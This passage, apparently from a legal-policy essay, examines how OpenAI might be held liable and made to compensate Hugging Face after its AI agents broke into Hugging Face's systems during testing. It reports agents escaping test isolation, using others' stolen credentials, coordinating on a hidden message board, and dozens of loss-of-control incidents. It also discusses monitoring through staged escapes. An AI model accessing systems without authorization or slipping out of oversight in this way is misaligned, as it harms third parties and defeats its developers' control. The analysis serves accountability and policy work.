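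Axios thinks a company's business helps predict its position. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models that only they control, while Nvidia sells chips and benefits from any model that increases demand for them. A gift of raw compute isn't neutral either, because if OpenAI had paid for $100 million of processor time, much of the money would probably have gone to Nvidia.

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face complicates paying the platform in compute. The Next Web (2026) reported that Delangue explained the sale partly by the platform's need for more compute, which Nvidia can presumably supply in abundance. The purchase still needed regulators' approval, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. If they approve it, any compute paid to Hugging Face would go to one of the richest companies in the world. Compute meant for Hugging Face's users would have to go to them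 directly, and they should be free to use chips that compete with Nvidia's.

### Helping attackers too

Models that help defenders find security flaws can also help attackers find them, as OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges. The July break-in showed how much damage OpenAI's models could do with their safeguards off. Giving people access to such models as compensation could therefore lead to more harm.

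David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, drew the opposite lesson, arguing on X that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models perform, because the refusals had impaired Hugging Face's defence. Hugging Face had more reason to complain, but it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That seems right. The safeguards blocked a legitimate user, so developers need a better way to recognise such users.

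OpenAI verifies organisations before admitting them to Daybreak and requires separate approval for the more sensitive models in Daybreak Red. By September, it had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces. The restrictions mostly affect which requests the models will carry out. In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber reproduced 85.6% of the known flaws in OpenAI's test, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Because the ordinary model was almost as capable, an attacker who got past its safeguards would have had much of the capability available to vetted users.

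Vetting also doesn't help if somebody steals an approved user's login. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials to break into Hugging Face, and a programme with 20,000 members would have many logins to steal. ITPro has reported that criminals exploit AI companies' promotional offers and resell the access at a discount. Because the models run on its own machines, a developer can reduce these risks by watching for suspicious use and closing accounts.

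It can't do that when someone runs an open model on donated processors. But attackers can already download the same models and rent processors, so giving compute to known defenders adds fairly little danger. The security objection is therefore strongest against trusted access. A developer has good reason to limit such access to people it can identify, even though this will exclude some volunteers who would have used it well.

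As with the forensic record, vetting gives the developer control over who receives the remedy. An outside reviewer should be able to see why the developer refused access and overrule the refusal if it was unjustified.

### Shares in the wrongdoer

Courts have also approved payment in a company's shares. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people whose faces were in them, and sold police forces a tool for searching the collection. Many of those people sued, partly under an Illinois law on biometric data. Clearview didn't have enough cash to pay a large settlement, and a judgment might have bankrupted it.

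In March 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave the claimants a 23% stake in the company. At its valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth:

0.23 × $225 million = $51.75 million

The claimants normally get money only if Clearview goes public, is bought, or is wound up. A court-appointed official can instead sell the stake, or demand 17% of the revenue Clearview earns between the settlement's approval and September 2027.

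More than 20 state attorneys general objected that the payment was uncertain and that the settlement did nothing to stop Clearview's conduct. The settlement also gave people who had sued Clearview for invading their privacy a financial stake in the company, which would be worth more if Clearview succeeded in selling searches of their faces.

OpenAI credits would have a milder version of this problem, because the victim would depend on the company that harmed it. The stake is otherwise a better payment than credits, because the claimants don't have to use Clearview's product, the official can turn the stake into cash, and its value doesn't depend on a list price that Clearview chose.

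The best reason for accepting the stake was that Clearview couldn't pay. That reason doesn't apply to OpenAI, which could easily have paid Hugging Face's clean-up costs in cash. A developer that can afford to pay cash should have to show why its own product would be better for the victim.

### Terms that would make it fair

Suppose OpenAI did agree to provide compute for defence. Five terms would remove most of the objections:

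- Recipients can take cash instead, equal to what providing the compute would cost OpenAI.
- Recipients choose the provider. They could spend the payment at any cloud company or on any developer's models, as Californians could buy any manufacturer's computer with Microsoft's money. OpenAI could still compete for their business.
- An auditor values the payment at what it costs OpenAI, not at list price. The auditor should count only what recipients actually use, and subtract any profit OpenAI makes from customers it gains through the gift. Otherwise, the payment could cost as little as Volkswagen's investment in Electrify America may have done.
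- There is no exclusivity. Recipients can use competing products, publish what they find and leave when they like. Nobody has to praise OpenAI or give it a credit card number for when the free period ends. OpenAI would also waive its ban on using output to develop competing models, at least for defensive tools.
- Somebody independent allocates the payment. A trustee would choose the recipients, publish the list and set aside a share for the users whose data the agents copied.

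A payment on these terms is almost the same as cash that the recipient has to spend on security. The terms would keep a developer from making a small payment look large by quoting list prices, though they wouldn't make $100 million the right amount. They would also make the offer less attractive to a developer that mainly wanted publicity.

Trusted access needs different treatment because only the developer can grant it, so a victim given cash instead couldn't buy it elsewhere. OpenAI should give it to any victim that can use it safely, without reducing the compensation it owes. Access costs OpenAI little to grant, and its value to the victim depends mostly on getting it in time.

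## Could a court or regulator order these remedies?

A court can order a developer to hand over traces, money or compute only if someone first shows that the developer broke the law. That is hard to show for the July break-in, because American hacking law is written for cases where a person meant to get in.

### Hacking law without a hacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access someone else's computer without authorization, and it also lets victims sue. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's computers without permission, but no employee had told them to.

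In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way round this. Part of the Act applies when someone "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby recklessly causes damage. The lawyers argue that running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world could be reckless. But recklessness about the damage isn't enough, because the access must also be intentional, and OpenAI would dispute that it was.

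Their precedents don't fill this gap. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled many computers. He hadn't meant to do any damage, but he had designed the program to enter computers he had no right to use, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge let a customer sue over a software update that had allegedly damaged a car. Morris and Porsche both meant to reach the machines they were accused of harming, whereas OpenAI had tried, however badly, to keep its agents away from the internet.

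A claimant could argue that OpenAI was wilfully blind. Under a 2011 Supreme Court patent decision, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. The best evidence against OpenAI is that it restarted its hacking tests three days after the agents had knocked out a server. But it first blocked the routes it knew about, which looks more like carelessness than deliberate avoidance.

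Another argument would attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI, as courts often attribute employees' knowledge to their company. One agent noted that its attack was "arguably unauthorized". But Cohen and colleagues wrote in August that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion.

The Act also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, and OpenAI would surely raise this in its defense. If Hugging Face overcame these obstacles, the available damages would match its losses well, because they include the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring the affected systems.

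California has its own computer crime law, and since January 2026 a second law has barred developers from using the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, relied on both when it sued OpenAI on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint, which OpenAI's spokesperson called "completely without merit". The second law only removes a defence, so LASST still has to show that OpenAI accessed the computers knowingly.

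British prosecutors would have a similar problem. The basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a possible gap where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that hacks by itself. The law firm adds that the next developer will find it harder to call such an attack unforeseeable.

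### Carelessness and dangerous activities

Negligence doesn't require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its losses.

The missed warnings make the first part fairly easy. In the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib discusses the message board that agents had set up by May. Someone at OpenAI noticed and deleted it but didn't raise the alarm. Salib thinks a person would react so calmly only if agents were trying this kind of thing all the time.

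OpenAI could reply that other developers have the same problem. Its spokesperson has already complained that California is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) suggests that this defense won't be enough. In that case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners had installed radios, but the court still found the owners of these two at fault because a whole industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution.

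The type of loss could cause more difficulty, because California's courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade, and the state's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019. Hugging Face has a better claim than those businesses did, since the agents entered its systems and altered some of its files. But it is unclear whether a court would treat that as property damage.

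Some lawyers would hold AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were. American law already does this for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because its developers admit that no safeguard is perfect. Judges and juries would no longer have to interpret the latest research to decide what reasonable care means, and developers would have to pay for harm whose costs now fall on others. Porcaro concedes that the category has traditionally covered risks of injury and property damage, and that courts would have to extend it to include stolen data.

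A further objection comes from a railway case, *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a Chicago suburb, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. The appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have caught the agents more than a day before the break-in, so ordinary care might well have been enough there too.

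Negligence therefore looks like the better claim for the events of July. Strict liability would matter more if a developer had monitored its agents properly and they had escaped anyway. Either claim would normally lead to damages, so a claimant who wants a different remedy needs another legal route.

### What a judge will order instead of money

The most direct route is an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a claimant seeking one must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that money would be inadequate, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that the order wouldn't harm the public interest. MercExchange had proved that eBay infringed its patent, but the Court rejected the lower court's view that an injunction should nearly always follow such proof.

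Compute fails this test because money can buy it, but the forensic record is a much stronger candidate. A judge could plausibly order OpenAI to tell Hugging Face what the agents took and where they put it, so that somebody could find and delete the copies. An order to publish the traces for researchers would be much harder to justify, because researchers aren't the injured party.

Paying for other people's defences has the same weakness. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about government policies, the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably can't issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. An earlier decision, *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), makes judges cautious about inventing remedies at all. Investors feared that a failing Mexican road company would give its assets to other creditors before they could win their case, and a judge froze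 the assets. The Supreme Court reversed the freeze 5–4 because English courts of equity, whose powers the federal courts inherited, had offered no such remedy in 1789. Those English courts also didn't order anyone to give the tools of a trade to the public.

These decisions don't bind state courts applying state law. That may help explain why LASST sued in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law, which gives judges broad power to prevent unlawful business practices. LASST doesn't own the computers that the agents entered, so it had to show a loss of its own. It cited the dozens of hours its staff had spent briefing regulators and others about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes LASST's argument more plausible.

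LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It isn't seeking damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes the order will push the industry to change how it develops models. The wording seems poorly suited to that, because if OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing in July, it could have obeyed the order and the break-in would still have happened. The order would also mostly repeat existing law, and it would be no more specific than the one LabMD persuaded a court to strike down.

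### Public nuisance and the lead-paint fund

A government can sue a company for creating a public nuisance and ask the court to make the company abate it. Many of the opioid lawsuits were based on this claim. Of the claims considered here, it is the most likely to result in a developer paying for other people's defences against the harm.

California's lead-paint case shows how a court can order companies to pay for removing a hazard. Santa Clara County sued paint makers in 2000, and other cities and counties joined. In 2014 a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing lead. The companies argued that this payment was damages, but an appeals court disagreed in 2017 because the money would be used to prevent future poisoning, not to repay anyone for past losses. Any money left after four years would also go back to the companies.

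The appeals court limited the fund to homes built before 1951 because it found too little evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes after 1950. That cut the fund to $409 million. In 2019, 19 years after the first lawsuit, the companies settled with the local governments for $305 million, about a quarter of the original award.

Courts in other states have been less receptive. In 2019, an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards abating the opioid epidemic. The state's Supreme Court reversed the order in 2021, partly because the company had no control over its drugs once it had sold them. In Ohio, a federal judge ordered three pharmacy chains to pay two counties $650 million, but Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims of this kind. The law is still unsettled, and in 2025 a federal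 appeals court revived a similar opioid case from West Virginia.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance on 16 November 2026. Oklahoma's main objection carries less weight here because OpenAI hadn't sold the agents and was running them on its own machines when they attacked. The objection is stronger in Florida's lawsuit, which also pleads nuisance, but over a product that the public uses (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

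Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents had entered their systems. These numbers should help Bonta show that the danger affects the public and not just one company.

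OpenAI's best reply may be that it has already ended any nuisance. It has isolated its tests more thoroughly, restricted internet access and added monitoring. In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson describes an "extensive and transparent effort" since July. Bonta responds partly that nobody can tell whether the nuisance has ended. He complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides how far the risk extends, and that the company answered his subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

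If Bonta wins, an abatement fund could pay to search for exposed credentials or repair the kind of software the agents escaped through. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes the underlying argument that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The lead-paint ruling suggests that a judge would want evidence linking each project to what OpenAI did. Compute would qualify only if the repair work needed it. A judge could order the release of parts of the forensic record if other companies needed them to remove a continuing danger.

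Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI made no profit from the break-in itself, but Bonta alleges that it misled its customers about safety, and those customers paid for subscriptions. A recent California law allows the attorney general to seek such profits and puts them in a fund for victims of consumer fraud. Hugging Face would be unlikely to receive any of the money.

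### After a conviction

A criminal court has wide powers to order remedies in kind, but only after a conviction or a guilty plea. Either is unlikely in this case because intent would be hard to prove. In June, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the order didn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

When a property crime causes a financial loss, federal judges must usually order restitution, in the sense of restoring what the victim lost. The restitution statute allows payment in kind, and if the victim agrees, the offender can provide services to the victim or to someone else. Hugging Face could therefore agree to let OpenAI give compute to the Hugging Face community instead of paying money. But restitution can't exceed the victim's losses, so if Hugging Face lost $3 million, its community would get $3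 million of compute.

Restitution may also not cover all of a victim's losses. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), a lender spent about $5 million investigating a fraud by one of its borrowers. The Supreme Court held that the statute's provision on investigation expenses covered only government investigations. Hugging Face's known costs include payments to outside forensic specialists, which it might not recover in a criminal case.

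The US Sentencing Guidelines, which advise federal judges, go further for organisations. As a condition of probation, a judge can order a company to remedy the harm from its offence and reduce the risk of further harm. If the court can reasonably estimate the future harm, it can make the company set up a trust fund to address it. The fund could pay for defences. A judge might also require the company to share warning signs from its records with others at risk.

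The guidelines favour fines over community service for companies, since a company can only pay people to do the service and a fine is simpler. They make an exception where a company's knowledge, facilities or skills "uniquely qualify" it to repair the damage. Tracing what OpenAI's agents had left around the internet could fit this exception well, but giving away general-purpose compute would fit it poorly. The guidelines reject endowing a university chair as community service unless it directly helps to prevent or correct the offence.

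Prosecutors can also agree terms in a guilty plea, as they did with BP. The Justice Department's current policy against payments to outside organisations would discourage them from including money for unrelated defenders.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can get

The FTC can order a company to change its practices, but the Supreme Court has made it much harder for the agency to obtain money. The FTC had won $1.27 billion from a payday lender that misled borrowers, relying on a provision that lets it ask a court for an injunction. In *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), the Court unanimously held that an injunction doesn't include paying people back. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route, which generally requires it to show that the company broke a specific rule or acted dishonestly.

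By October 2026, the FTC had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers. CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Such an investigation can end without any action.

An FTC order might require the developer to keep better logs and show them to an assessor or the agency. This would preserve the forensic record, but victims and researchers would not get access to it. The FTC has no obvious power to make a developer pay for strangers' defences or give away compute, though a developer could agree to do so in a settlement.

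### Europe and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to test the models itself. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales.

None of this compensates a victim. The fines go to the public budget, and the Commission must protect the trade secrets in any records it gets. Hugging Face would benefit only indirectly, from safer models. However, the Act has something like a consent decree. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a risk across the EU, the Commission can make them binding. OpenAI's voluntary promise to monitor its most capable models during tests would be an obvious candidate.

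The Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. In early December, a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

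The companies have a serious argument that the Act doesn't apply. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. OpenAI never sold the prototype that accounted for most of its agents.

The Commission could point to a different part of the Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from "the development" of those models as well as from their sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol when it was already on sale. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act seems to define such testing as a planned trial, and OpenAI had planned to keep its tests out of real-world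 conditions.

The Commission's powers took effect about three weeks after the attack ended, so OpenAI could object to a fine for anything that happened before then. The Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU, since the duty concerns risks to Europe.

Overall, the Commission has a reasonable case over GPT-5.6 Sol and a weaker one over the prototype.

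### The lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) asked a San Francisco judge to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This is a much larger remedy than any Delangue wanted.

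The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists some of the practices they call unlawful, including using AI systems to improve themselves and pursuing superintelligence. Much of their evidence consists of warnings from the companies' own executives. When that account appeared, a day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled.

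The nonprofits will find it hard to get everything they want. An executive's warning that a technology might one day be catastrophic is evidence of risk, but it doesn't show that a particular company is breaking the law now. A judge would also have to decide what counts as a new model and supervise five companies' research. Florida's attorney general made a narrower request in September, asking a court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. A court could supervise that order more easily because it could appoint the overseer instead of directing the research itself.

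Neither request would require OpenAI to release the forensic record, pay for defences or provide compute. But if either succeeded even in part, OpenAI would have a strong reason to offer such remedies in exchange for permission to continue.

### Why a settlement is likelier

The table compares what each route could probably deliver if the case succeeded.

| Route | Forensic record | Defences for others | Compute or model access |
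|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction for the victim | The parts that concern the victim | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Public nuisance | What others need to remove a danger | Yes, through a fund | Only if the repair work needs it |
| Criminal restitution | No | If the victim agrees, up to its losses | If the victim agrees, up to its losses |
| Remedial order after a conviction | Warnings to others at risk | Possibly, through a trust fund | Only to repair the harm |
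| FTC order | To the agency or an assessor | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| European Commission | To the Commission | No | No |
| Settlement | If the parties agree | If the parties agree | If the parties agree |

A settlement can include all three remedies because the developer consents to them. But under *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the terms of a consent decree must stay within the general subject of the case and further the purpose of the law on which the case is based.

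Both sides in California have reasons to settle. Bonta's nuisance claim is new, and the lead-paint case took almost two decades. OpenAI would want to avoid a trial at which the state could make its internal messages public. The size of the penalty is also very uncertain. California law allows up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. If a judge treated each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation, the total would be:

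700 × 2 × $2,500 = $3.5 million

But if the judge counted every customer who had relied on a misleading safety promise, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. OpenAI might make large concessions to avoid that risk.

Google and Character.AI settled the first lawsuit against an AI chatbot company before trial, and Snap and TikTok did the same in a case about social media addiction. Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) list these settlements in *Designing Technology Remedies*, a guide for lawyers and judges from the Knight-Georgetown Institute and two partners. Meta and Google went to trial in the addiction case and lost, and the jury awarded $6 million. The guide argues that large companies can absorb such payments without changing how they behave.

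Its recommendations draw on nearly 100 earlier orders and settlements, along with interviews and discussions among litigators, researchers and officials. One of the partners, Tech Justice Law, represents people suing chatbot companies, so the guide unsurprisingly favours strong remedies. It was also written for products that harm their users, not agents that attack strangers. Even so, much of its advice on enforcement would carry over:

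- An independent monitor should report regularly and have the power to audit the company.
- A senior manager should be responsible for compliance, and the company should tie staff pay and targets to the aims of the settlement.
- The company should have to measure whether the harm is falling, using outside measurements as well as its own.
- The public should have access to a repository of documents from the case, and independent researchers should have legal protection when they study the company.

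The guide doesn't generally recommend compulsory staff training, which FTC settlements often include, because nobody has shown that training improves a product's design. It also avoids remedies that depend on users' consent, another common term, because people stop reading consent requests.

The number of reported escapes would be a bad measure of an AI developer's compliance, because the developer could lower the count by looking less carefully. The monitor could instead stage escapes without warning and record how many the developer's systems catch, and how quickly. If the settlement required OpenAI to catch 95% of staged escapes within 30 minutes, a judge could tell whether it had complied.

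The document repository is the guide's closest equivalent to Delangue's request for the traces. To be enforceable, the settlement would have to list the types of record to be released, set a date for each release and name someone other than OpenAI to decide disputes over redactions. The guide contains little that applies to compute, but it does say that a company's payments can support independent research or public programmes. A term requiring such payments would have to specify the amounts, recipients and dates just as precisely.

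Bonta represents the public in the California negotiations, so he could accept penalties and a monitor without getting anything for Hugging Face. If he did obtain something for Hugging Face or its users and OpenAI failed to deliver it, normally only the state could go back to court, unless the settlement gave them that right too.
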